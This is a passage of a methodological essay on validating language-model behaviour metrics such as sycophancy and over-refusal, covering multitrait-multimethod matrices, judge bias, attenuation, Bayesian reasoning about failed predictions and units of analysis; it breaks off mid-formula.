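A network's predictions can come true merely because of how researchers measured the constructs. Suppose a theory predicts that sycophantic models also over-refuse, and that neither tendency correlates with social bias. A team has one judge model score free text for sycophancy and over-refusal, and measures bias with multiple-choice questions. If the judge scores apologetic responses high on both sycophancy and over-refusal, the team will find the predicted pattern even if the theory is false. Campbell and Fiske (1959) described the same problem with questionnaires and observed behaviour in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, and proposed a way to detect it.

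Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait, their word for a construct, and a method. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method and not from the construct. Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts scores on an anxiety questionnaire, but it is what a researcher studying that habit wants to measure.

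To pull construct and method apart, a researcher measures at least two constructs by at least two methods each and correlates every score with every other. Campbell and Fiske judge the resulting table by four criteria:

1. Two methods of measuring the same construct should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods.
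3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.
4. The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, which means that different metrics of one construct agree. The other criteria concern discriminant validity, which means that a metric is distinct from metrics of constructs it is not meant to measure.

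### A worked matrix

A hypothetical team scores many models for sycophancy and over-refusal, measuring each with both multiple-choice items and a judge that reads free text. The two constructs are unrelated. In each score, 60% of the variance comes from the construct, 16% from the format (some models favour option A, for instance), 9% from a repeatable influence on that test alone, and 15% from noise. If a source affects two scores equally and in the same direction, it adds its share of the variance to their correlation. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

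| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Over-refusal, multiple choice | Sycophancy, judged text | Over-refusal, judged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (.85) | | | |
| Over-refusal, multiple choice | .16 | (.85) | | |
| Sycophancy, judged text | .60 | .00 | (.85) | |
| Over-refusal, judged text | .00 | .60 | .16 | (.85) |

The two sycophancy tests correlate at .60, as do the two over-refusal tests. These values are far above the correlations between sycophancy and over-refusal, which are .00 when the methods differ and .16 when the method is the same. The matrix passes the first three criteria. The fourth compares patterns of correlations between constructs, so it needs at least three constructs, because two have only one relation between them.

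The 60% could come entirely from apologetic wording rather than from the constructs. This could happen if the same language model wrote the multiple-choice answer key and judged the free text, and counted an apology as a sign of both giving in and refusing.

| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Over-refusal, multiple choice | Sycophancy, judged text | Over-refusal, judged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
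| Sycophancy, multiple choice | (.85) | | | |
| Over-refusal, multiple choice | .76 | (.85) | | |
| Sycophancy, judged text | .60 | .60 | (.85) | |
| Over-refusal, judged text | .60 | .60 | .76 | (.85) |

The two sycophancy tests still correlate at .60, so a paper that reported only this figure would look as convincing as before. But the matrix fails the second and third criteria, because the multiple-choice sycophancy test correlates equally strongly with the judge's over-refusal score and more strongly with the multiple-choice over-refusal test.

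These figures would also appear if sycophancy and over-refusal were one attribute under two names. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise including constructs that should in theory be independent, and choosing methods with no obvious reason to share variance. Even then, a researcher can show only that a metric is separate from the other constructs in the matrix.

Most of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske found did badly. In one from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" correlated with one another between .63 and .78, but their ratings of honesty correlated only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. In a study of rats, hunger and thirst measured on an activity wheel correlated .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself when repeated. In their best example, trainee clinical psychologists' ratings of their own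 assertiveness correlated .46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but slightly higher, at .48, with how talkative their teammates found them.

### Self-descriptions, judges and human observers

Researchers can also have language models describe themselves in questionnaires, which is an inexpensive additional method. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 statements to agree or disagree with and 60 scenarios, all about things language models do, such as adding context nobody asked for. Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, produced five dimensions from the statements: Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness and Verbosity. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, engaging with the request and structuring the answer.

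Contreras then collected 2,500 free-text responses, five from each model to each of 20 prompts. Three judge models rated them on the same dimensions, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Averaged over the five dimensions, the human and judge scores for the 25 models correlated .51. The models' self-descriptions correlated .09 with the human ratings and .13 with the judges'. The questionnaire had excellent internal reliability, at least .93 on every dimension, but this only measures agreement among answers to similar statements. Even on the scenario items, which were written for the same constructs, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the self-descriptions.

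Responsiveness was the odd case. In the first version of the paper, self-descriptions correlated .53 with the judges' ratings and .04 with the human ratings, although judges and humans correlated .59 with each other. Contreras argued that no single construct could produce these three numbers. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose one construct is the only thing the three measures have in common. Let its correlations with self-descriptions, judge ratings and human ratings be a, b and c, none of them negative.
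2. Two measures that share only this construct correlate at the product of their links to it. So self-descriptions and judges correlate ab, judges and humans bc, and self-descriptions and humans ac.
3. Multiplying the first two gives ab²c, which is b² times ac.
4. A squared correlation cannot exceed 1, so ac must be at least as large as that product.
5. The product is .53 × .59, or about .31, but the observed correlation between self-descriptions and humans was .04. To fit, b² would have to be nearly 8.

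Judges and self-descriptions would then have to share something that human observers do not respond to. The algebra holds for true correlations, but these are estimates from 25 models.

A later version of the paper weakens the case further. Contreras had averaged the items without reversing the scores of those that point the other way, including 11 of the 29 Responsiveness items. Correct scoring raises the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings from .04 to .18. That is still below the minimum of about .31, but resampling the models gives a 95% interval for the difference of −.36 to +.07. Because this interval includes zero, a single construct is still possible, and Contreras now calls the pattern suggestive. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gives p = .042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five dimensions.

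The correlation between judges and self-descriptions remained intact, at .67, after controlling for response length, formatting and exclamation marks, so if the two share something, it isn't an obvious surface feature. Contreras suggests that both reflect an idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which is plausible but untested.

The same data contain firmer evidence of method variance in judges. Contreras defines Verbosity as elaboration that nobody requested, so a long answer to a question that needs one should not count. Yet the judges' Verbosity ratings correlated .87 with the number of words in a model's responses, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

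### Response bias in psychological profiles

Much of the apparent agreement within a questionnaire can come from the answer scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and a set of scales and tasks about risk-taking. They compared the models with large human samples, including 20,993 people for the inventory. The inventory measures the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits, one of which is neuroticism. Some of its items point toward the trait ("I worry about things") and others away from it ("I keep my cool"). Meyer and colleagues write the response of model i to item j as

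x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the model's level of the trait, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for items that point toward the trait and −1 for items that point away. The response bias b is a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the item is about.

A model with average neuroticism (θ = 3 on a five-point scale) and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both worry items and calm items. A questionnaire made only of worry items would make it look anxious, with a neuroticism score of 4, while one made only of calm items, scored in reverse, would make it look calm, with a score of 2.

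Average answers to the two kinds of item also show whether trait differences or bias accounts for more of the variation across models. Trait differences push a model's two averages in opposite directions, while bias pushes them in the same direction. Across the five traits, the averages correlated between −.69 and −.82 among humans and between +.61 and +.81 among language models. For a correlation ρ, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 9–16% for humans and 81–90% for the models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' range only to about 78–87%.

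These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's answers that is meaningless. If developers train their models toward a similar character, little trait variation remains, and a modest bias can account for most of it. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, which matched the human median on two of the five traits.

Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in behavioural tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model biased toward answering B appears risk-seeking. Across 29 scales and tasks, the share of reversed items correlated −.95 with how well the items agreed with one another, so the scales that looked most reliable were the least able to separate trait from bias. A multiple-choice sycophancy test in which the flattering answer is always A has the same fault. Balancing the answer positions removes this bias, but not a judge's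 bias toward long answers.

Discriminant validity failed in a second Big Five study. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families, using the inventory whose items best suited language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that instruction tuning had moved scores toward socially desirable answers. This tuning or a response bias could have helped merge the traits, but the high correlations alone do not show which did.

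*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), however, reports that repeated questionnaires yield stable information specific to each model, though less so across languages. This is compatible with the bias account. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, so a stable profile can identify a model without measuring its personality.

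Narrower questions predict behaviour better under some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about a specific behaviour and then tested that behaviour in varied settings. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, self-descriptions correlated .67 with behaviour for honesty and .47 for sycophancy, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the prompt for the test, so the two measures share a method.

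### Harm metrics that share a judge

Suppose a benchmark uses one judge to score both hateful language and dangerous medical advice. If the two constructs are unrelated but response length accounts for 40% of the variance in each score, the scores will still correlate .40 across models. A correlation of .40 is therefore not enough to show that some models are generally more harmful. This problem arises when features that vary between models affect the judge's scores on both constructs. A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't cause it, because adding a constant to all scores leaves correlations unchanged.

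This problem is probably more serious for some constructs than for others. In the study of 25 models, the three judges agreed well on Guardedness, which includes over-refusal, and their ratings correlated .63 with human ratings. On Deference, the dimension closest to sycophancy, the judges often disagreed, and their ratings correlated only .25 with human ratings. Contreras did not test harm metrics, but a shared judge seems less risky for spotting a refusal than for deciding whether a response is harmful.

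One remedy is to have different judges score different constructs. If the .40 correlation falls to near zero when one judge scores hate and another scores medical advice, the shared judge was producing it, but if it persists, both judges may favor longer responses. Using judges from different developers helps, as does barring each from scoring its own developer's models, but a panel of three judges still produced the .87 correlation with word count. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, with agreement between very similar methods at the reliability end and agreement between very different methods at the validity end. Agreement between two language models following the same written instructions is near the reliability end.

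Human observers are a more independent check, but they need to supply many ratings. Contreras collected 906, or about 36 per model, and the reliability of the resulting model averages ranged from .31 to .62. At a reliability of .31, even a perfect metric could correlate only about .56 (the square root of .31) with the human scores. People can also let a general impression affect every rating, as the schoolchildren apparently did, so it is better for different people to rate different constructs.

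Behavioural outcomes, such as whether a model abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer, require no raters, and a probe is another method. These measures also need validating. Contreras counted phrases that typically signal a refusal, and the counts correlated −.42 with human ratings of Guardedness. The prompts were meant to draw out degrees of caution, not outright refusals, and the phrase list apparently picked up polite deflections instead.

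## When a failed prediction counts against a metric

In the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested, fine-tuning lowered the SycEval score and raised the ELEPHANT score. This contradicts the prediction that two measures of sycophancy would move together, but the result alone is not enough to determine why the prediction failed. One of the metrics may measure something other than sycophancy, sycophancy may not be a single attribute, or the base models' incoherent responses may have made the comparison unreliable.

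A prediction about a metric depends on several claims at once. Write M for the claim that the metric measures the construct, T for the theory that links the construct to other things, S for the claim that the study was sound, and P for the predicted result. Then

if M and T and S, then P.

If P turns out to be false, all that follows is that at least one of M, T and S is false.

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, divides the claims more finely, to include the theory under test, auxiliary theories about the instruments and the subject matter, a clause that other things are equal, and a statement that the experimenters did what they report. One example is a study of whether introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. The experimenter tells students they have failed an exam, asks them to make up stories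 about pictures, and scores the stories for a wish for company. The prediction could fail because the scores do not measure that wish, or because good students get angry at the marker instead of anxious, while poor students expected to fail anyway.

A validation study tests whether a metric is valid, so the theory behind the prediction becomes an auxiliary claim, as the instrument's validity is in most research. The validity of any other metric involved is also an auxiliary claim. For example, testing the prediction that sycophantic models are less honest also requires a valid measure of honesty. If a prediction rests on five independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five are true is 0.59.

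### Fresh data and the stop sign

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study did not test the hypothesis properly. An investigator who finds a specific fault in the procedure should run an adequate study and report nothing in the meantime. One who blames the test can revise it, and one who blames the network can split the construct or add a condition to a law. Any such revision, even a new way of scoring the old test, must be checked against new data, because the investigator may have only fitted the laws to peculiarities of the first sample.

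One could explain Yang and colleagues' result, for example, by splitting sycophancy into giving up right answers, which SycEval would measure, and validating the user, which ELEPHANT would measure. But this split was based on the scores it explains, so it still needs to be tested on new models or new training runs, where it could fail.

The advice to report nothing about a faulty study is risky. Investigators are more likely to search for a fault after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one, so the published record would contain too many successes. It is safer to publish the result and describe the fault.

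A developer may keep trusting a test whose results conflict with the theory, and may turn out to be right, but Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test when other people want to use it. If a proper study of a published test comes out essentially negative, they want the result reported "as a stop sign" until someone reconciles the test with the construct or abandons the test. Users can follow this rule without knowing which claim was false. A company choosing the less sycophantic of two models cannot rely on a score whose meaning is in doubt, even if the fault later turns out to lie in the theory.

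### How the blame divides

Cronbach and Meehl would blame a failed prediction on the test if a large and varied body of evidence supports the theory, and would revise the theory if the evidence for the test is stronger. They thought most cases in psychology fell between these two. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how to divide the blame between test and theory in those cases.

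Suppose researchers assign a probability of 0.7 to the metric being valid and, independently, 0.9 to the theory being right. If the metric is valid and the theory is right, the prediction still has a 0.1 probability of failing because of noise or a fault in the study. Otherwise, the probability of failure is only 0.7, because the prediction can come true by luck.

| Case | Probability before | Chance of failure | Product | Probability after a failure |
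|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric valid, theory right | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 19.6% |
| Metric valid, theory wrong | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.049 | 15.2% |
| Metric invalid, theory right | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.189 | 58.7% |
| Metric invalid, theory wrong | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.021 | 6.5% |

The products sum to 0.322, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The metric's probability is now 19.6% + 15.2%, or about 35%, and the theory's is 19.6% + 58.7%, or about 78%. The metric's probability has fallen by half and the theory's by about an eighth, because the metric had less support to begin with.

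If the theory's prior had been 0.50, the same failure would have lowered the theory's probability to 0.29 and the metric's only to 0.57. Theories about how sycophancy relates to other attributes are new and mostly untested, so a single failure is weak evidence against a sycophancy metric. But failures add up. If a second prediction in the original example also fails, and it rests on a different theory with a prior of 0.90, the metric's probability falls from 0.35 to about 0.11. If both predictions had rested on the same theory, an error in that theory could have explained both failures.

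When two metrics of the same construct fail to correlate, adding a third can help locate the fault. Schimmack considers three independent methods the minimum for quantifying validity. If metrics A and C correlate at .60 while B correlates at only .10 with each, B is the most likely to be at fault, unless A and C share a method.

Researchers can also abuse their freedom to choose what to blame. *Rationality in Psychological Research* (Serlin and Lapsley, 1985) describes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that scientists protect the core of a theory by blaming failures on the auxiliary claims around it. In one history of the IQ debate, researchers who believed that differences in intelligence are inherited blamed unexpected scores first on badly administered tests and then on culturally biased ones. Lakatos accepted such repairs if they led to new predictions and some of those came true. *Appraising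 and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) adds that a theory is worth rescuing if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions. A newly published metric has no such record, so its makers have little basis for explaining away its early failures.

### Predictions that nearly any metric would pass

The calculation above assumed that a prediction succeeds only 30% of the time when the metric or the theory is wrong, but many predictions succeed much more often than that. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that better measurement makes a physicist's test harder to pass, because a physical theory usually predicts a number and a precise instrument will reveal a small error. Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups almost never have exactly equal averages, so a perfectly precise study of a worthless theory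 would still find a difference in the predicted direction about half the time.

The underlying problem is that everything in the social sciences correlates with everything else to some extent, which Meehl called the crud factor. In 1966, a testing programme gave a questionnaire to 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. Meehl and the psychologist David Lykken compared every pair of 45 variables from it, including birth order, religion and hobbies, and found that 92% of the 990 pairs had a statistically significant relation. For example, 83% of Baptist students enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans.

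Meehl estimated the effect on theory testing by imagining a researcher who picks a theory, two variables and a direction at random, in a field where the average correlation is .30. With 37 people in each of two groups, a typical size at the time, a significance test would detect the difference about 64% of the time. The predicted direction would be right half the time, so the worthless theory would succeed in about one study in three. Many researchers assume the rate is one in twenty because they use a 5% significance level.

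The problem can be worse for language models. If nearly all the correlations in a field are positive and the researcher predicts a positive one, the worthless theory succeeds 64% of the time. Meehl found that correlations among the MMPI's clinical scales were almost always positive, typically around .35 to .40, and benchmark scores that rise together as models improve would also be positively correlated. Passing is then weak evidence that a metric is valid. In the Bayesian example, a success would raise the probability that the metric is valid from 0.70 to only 0.76, compared with 0.87 if invalid metrics passed 30% of the time.

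Serlin and Lapsley reply that real theories are not random guesses, because researchers deduce the direction from the theory. This is fair, but it does not help much with validation, because a rival explanation, such as a judge that rewards long answers, may predict the same direction. Their "good-enough principle" is more useful. It requires researchers to state in advance how large an effect must be to count, so a trivial effect in the right direction does not support the theory, however large the study.

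*Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* (Leventhal, 1994) blames the paradox on directional predictions, not significance tests, and recommends testing several predictions of the same theory. Four independent predictions that each have an even chance of success will all succeed by luck only one time in sixteen. But four predictions of a positive correlation are hardly independent if one general influence raises all the scores together. Predicting a mixture of positive, negative and near-zero correlations would be better.

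In the post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the paradox but doubts that psychologists should respond by building strong, physics-like models, because they grossly oversimplify human behaviour. He suggests that psychologists build the best models they can and replace them as they fail. This approach suits a network for sycophancy, where exact predicted values would be guesses, but even a provisional model has to rule out some results.

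Orben and Lakens (2020) warn in *Crud (Re)Defined* that psychologists can use the crud factor as an excuse to disregard results they do not like. Its size is also not well known. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022) reports that the middle 95% of non-significant correlations ran from 0 to .21 in absolute value. But leaving out the significant correlations removes most of the large ones, so .21 is not an upper limit. Makers of a metric could estimate the local crud factor directly by correlating their scores with those of many unrelated benchmarks. Their metric's correlation with another metric of the same construct should clearly exceed its typical correlation with those benchmarks.

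Meehl exempts pure experiments, in which researchers assign the treatment at random. The exemption covers training copies of one model on different data, chosen at random for each copy, but not comparing models from different companies. It also does not cover experiments whose interpretation depends on an attribute the subjects already had, such as a test of whether flattery affects large models more than small ones.

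### Ranking predictions by risk

A prediction is risky when it would probably fail if the theory were false. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, an explanation of Meehl's approach, recommends comparing the range of values a theory allows with the range that seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose correlations between model metrics could plausibly lie anywhere from −.20 to .80, with every value equally likely.

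| Prediction | Example | Plausible results that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Two sycophancy metrics correlate positively. | 80% |
| Order | They correlate more with each other than either does with a given bias metric. | About 33% |
| Range | They correlate between .30 and .60. | 30% |
| Zero | A sycophancy metric and a bias metric correlate between −.10 and .10. | 20% |
| Interaction | Two metrics correlate between .30 and .60 when users state an opinion, and between −.10 and .10 when they do not. | 6% |

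The percentages for order and interaction also assume that the correlations vary independently. The ranking depends on the details, since a range as wide as "between .10 and .80" rules out little. A metric consisting of pure noise would pass a test that predicts a zero correlation, so such a prediction is useful only for a metric that has already shown substantial correlations where the theory predicts them.

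A nonsignificant correlation does not establish that the true correlation is zero, because a small study might miss a large one. PsyTeachR's teaching guide *Equivalence Testing* explains how to choose bounds that mark the smallest effect of interest, then test whether the data exclude effects beyond them. With 20 models, even an observed correlation of exactly zero would exclude only true correlations beyond about ±.38. Excluding those beyond ±.20 would take about 70 models.

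### Noise, small samples and apparent failures

Noise in the scores makes correlations smaller. If the random errors in two metrics are unrelated to each other and to the constructs, the correlation to expect is

r expected = r true × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

Noise in two metrics lowers the correlation between them, an effect psychologists call attenuation. The noise increases the variance of each score, which is in the denominator of r, but on average adds nothing to the products in the numerator. With a true correlation of .60 and reliabilities of .7 and .8, researchers should expect an observed correlation of .60 × √.56, or about .45.

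Suppose they test 20 models and observe a correlation, r, of .10. To get a 95% interval, they convert r to Fisher's z, which is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert the results back. Here z is 0.100 and the margin is 0.475, so the interval for the correlation runs from about −.36 to .52. It includes both the predicted .45 and 0, so the result refutes neither the prediction nor the claim that the metrics are unrelated. With 30 models, an observed .10 would just exclude .45. These calculations assume the models are independent, and the interval would be wider if some were related.

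A study of this size should not have been used to test the prediction, because if the expected correlation is .45, 20 models give only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. Meehl calls it "a gross abuse of the theory" to test one with even a 60% chance of detecting the predicted effect, and compares it to checking for acids with a jar of test papers of which 40% give the wrong answer. In the Bayesian example, if the chance of failure when both claims hold rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance of failure otherwise stays at 0.7, a failure lowers the probability that the metric is valid only from 0.70 to 0.63.

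Researchers can also use attenuation to excuse a failed prediction, so they should measure reliability before they test the prediction. The attenuation formula does not apply when the metrics share errors, as they may if one judge scores both.

### A single score for the whole pattern

Researchers who predict many correlations may want one number for how well their predictions fit the data. Westen and Rosenthal (2003), in *Quantifying Construct Validity*, propose two options. Their "alerting" index is the correlation between the predicted correlations and the observed ones, after converting the observed ones to Fisher's z. Their "contrast" index also accounts for how large the observed correlations are and how strongly the comparison measures correlate with each other.

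They tried both indices on a new measure of histrionic (dramatic and attention-seeking) personality in adolescents, using 266 clinicians' descriptions of patients. They predicted the measure's correlations with ratings of ten personality disorders and obtained an alerting index of .90 and a contrast index of .72. They concluded that they understood the construct very well, but three correlations they had predicted to be −.50 were −.20, −.15 and −.02.

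A made-up example for a sycophancy metric shows the flaw more clearly. Suppose there are 200 models, enough to make sampling error small.

| Comparison measure | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Another sycophancy metric | .60 | .50 |
| Praise for poor work | .30 | .40 |
| Response length | .00 | .30 |
| Honesty | −.30 | .20 |

Both columns fall in equal steps, so they correlate perfectly, and the alerting index is still .999 after the conversion to Fisher's z. But the discriminant predictions failed. The metric was predicted to be unrelated to response length and negatively related to honesty, and it correlates positively with both.

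This happens because a correlation does not depend on the overall level or spread of the numbers. The contrast index is sensitive to spread. When Westen and Rosenthal shrank a set of observed correlations to a tenth of their size on Fisher's scale, the contrast index fell from .80 to .10, while the alerting index stayed at .96. But the contrast weights sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every observed correlation on Fisher's scale leaves the weighted sum unchanged. An influence that raises all the correlations together, such as a shared judge, can therefore go undetected by both indices.

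Westen and Rosenthal acknowledge that neither index measures the distance between predicted and observed values, and they mention average distance as a possible addition. In the made-up example, that average is .25. Reporting each prediction with its interval and result is more informative than any of these summaries because it shows which predictions failed.

### What to write down in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. According to Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, choosing what to put in the form often feels like guesswork. If the makers of a metric can only guess at the predictions, the theory probably needs more work before anyone tests the metric against it. A pre-registered network should contain:

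1. A definition of the construct and the exact version of the metric, including its prompts, judge and scoring code. A change to any of these creates a metric that needs new evidence.
2. Each predicted relation, the reasoning behind it, the values that would fit and the values that seemed plausible beforehand. Some predictions should be near zero or negative, and some should conflict with a named rival explanation.
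3. The reliability of each score, estimated from separate data, with the correlation to expect after attenuation and the number of models the study needs.
4. The auxiliary claims and a separate check on each. If the study involves training a model to flatter, for instance, human readers should confirm that it flatters before anyone looks at the metric.
5. The probabilities that the makers give to the metric and to each theory, so that they cannot decide after a failure which one they had doubted.
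6. New items and models to set aside for testing any revision.
7. The results that would lead the makers to withdraw the metric or warn people not to use it, and a commitment to publish every result, including those from faulty studies.

For the two metrics with reliabilities of .7 and .8, one entry might predict a true correlation of at least .60, which means an observed correlation of about .45 or more, and specify a test on 60 independent models. The prediction fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation lies below .45. The result supports the prediction if the interval lies entirely above .20, the makers' estimate of the crud factor, and extends to .45 or higher. Any other result is inconclusive. If the observed correlation were .10, the interval would run from −.16 to .35 and the prediction would fail. If it were .45, the interval would run from .22 to .63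 and the result would support the prediction. If it were .30, the interval would run from .05 to .51, which is inconclusive, and the makers would need to test more models.

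## Models, prompts and items as units of analysis

The unit of analysis is what each data point in a correlation stands for. Anyone who plans to test a prediction on 60 independent models has to decide whether models are the right unit and what makes two models independent. If a theory predicts that sycophancy correlates with warmth (how friendly and caring a response sounds), the prediction could be any of four claims, depending on the unit of analysis.

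| Each data point is | The claim | A theory that would predict it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Models that are warmer on average are more sycophantic on average. | Developers who reward friendliness also reward agreement. |
| A prompt given to one model | The model agrees more on the prompts where it is warmer. | A friendly opening makes agreement more likely later in the response. |
| A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training | As training makes the model warmer, it also makes it more sycophantic. | The training examples are both warm and agreeable. |
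| A conversation rated by people | People give higher warmth ratings to the conversations they rate as more sycophantic. | People hear agreement as warmth. |

The unit of analysis for the Social Sycophancy Scale is a rated conversation. Its correlations with people's other ratings support claims about conversations but do not show which models are more sycophantic, because the same correlations could appear even if one model produced all the conversations.

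### When the levels have opposite signs

Covariance is the average product of two scores' distances from their means, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. If every model answers the same number of prompts, the covariance in the pooled data has two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the models' averages + average covariance within models

Here is a made-up example with three models and three prompts. Each cell gives a warmth score and then a sycophancy score.

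| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| C | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |

The models' averages lie −2, 0 and 2 points from the overall mean on both scores, so the covariance between models is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. Within each model, warmth rises by a point whenever sycophancy falls by a point, which gives a covariance of −0.67. The two covariances add up to 2.00. Each score has a variance of 3.33, so the pooled correlation is 2.00/3.33, or .60, even though the correlation is 1 across the models' averages and −1 within every model.

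This could happen if developers who want friendly models also make them agreeable, while each model uses kind words to soften its disagreements. A relation that reverses when the data are split into groups is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation of .60 describes neither the relation between models nor the relation within them, and it depends on the choice of prompts. If the prompts spread each model's scores twice as widely, the within-model part would be −2.67 and the pooled correlation would be zero.

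In the scores that Yang and colleagues collected from three open models, the correlation between SycEval and ELEPHANT changes sign with the unit of analysis. It is .98 across models when each model's base, fine-tuned and final versions are averaged, −.87 within the training runs, and −.38 across all nine points. Three models are too few to establish any of these values, and the negative within-run correlation depends mostly on the doubtful scores of the base models. From supervised fine-tuning to the final version, the two scores moved in the same direction in all three models, so the sign can also depend on the stage of training.

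### Which level a theory speaks about

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. People make more errors when they are forced to type faster, yet faster typists usually make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate.

In 2004, Peter Molenaar argued that patterns across people match patterns within one person only if the process is ergodic. An ergodic process must be stationary, which rules out trends over time, and homogeneous, meaning the same process governs everyone. Molenaar thought people were very unlikely to meet these conditions and concluded that psychometrics was "incomplete" without the scientific study of individuals (quoted in MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*). In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*,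 Molenaar and Campbell call for replacing standard analyses with analyses of variation within persons wherever the conditions fail.

A language model meets the first condition, stability over time, more easily than a person does. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same between conversations unless the developer replaces the model without changing its name. A series of checkpoints breaks the condition because training is meant to change the model. The second condition, that the same process governs every model, fails whenever a benchmark can rank models, because models governed by the same process would have equal long-run averages. Anyone who trusts a sycophancy ranking therefore cannot assume that a correlation across models also holds within each one.

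Borsboom and Haslbeck accept Molenaar's point about statistical inference but think that evidence from one level can still bear on a theory about the other. For example, researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. Most psychological theories have implications for both levels. Borsboom and Haslbeck recommend writing the theory as equations to work out these implications, because intuition is a poor guide.

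Even a very small equation helps with warmth. Suppose that in every model

sycophancy = baseline + 0.5 × warmth

so that warmer responses are more sycophantic. If developers of warm models also train harder against sycophancy, a model that is one point warmer on average might have a baseline 0.8 points lower. Across models, sycophancy would then fall by 0.3 for each point of warmth. A negative correlation across models would count against the theory only in combination with an assumption about developers. Theories about how a model produces its responses are better tested on prompts within a model, and theories about training on checkpoints or on copies trained differently. Correlations across models suit claims about how products differ, which is what a company choosing between them needs to know.

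Studies that look for the dimensions behind safety scores mostly analyze differences between models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models and found that three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain most of the variance between models. These factors are useful for describing how the available models differ, but they do not imply that any single model contains three separate dispositions. The number of factors is also uncertain. Only 134 models entered that part of the analysis, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

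### Forty models can carry the information of thirteen

Models are related in ways that participants in a psychology study usually are not. Developers fine-tune several models from one base model, and different developers train on much of the same text. Some also train a model on another model's responses (distillation), which can make rival companies' models alike. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and warned that many entries are modified copies of a few base models.

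Suppose a researcher correlates warmth with sycophancy across 40 models, which come from eight families of five. On both scores, two models from the same family correlate at .7, meaning that 70% of the variance lies between families. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise correlation. If warmth and sycophancy are in fact unrelated, the calculation goes as follows:

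1. Put both scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation is then roughly the average of 40 products, one per model, of warmth times sycophancy.
2. If the models were unrelated, the variance of that average would be 1/40.
3. Products from two models in the same family correlate at .7 × .7, or .49, because two products resemble each other only as far as both the warmth scores and the sycophancy scores do.
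4. Each model has four siblings, so the variance is really (1 + 4 × .49)/40, or 2.96/40.
5. This is the variance that 40/2.96, or about 13.5, unrelated models would give.

For n models in families of m, with within-family correlations ρx and ρy on the two scores, the general formula is

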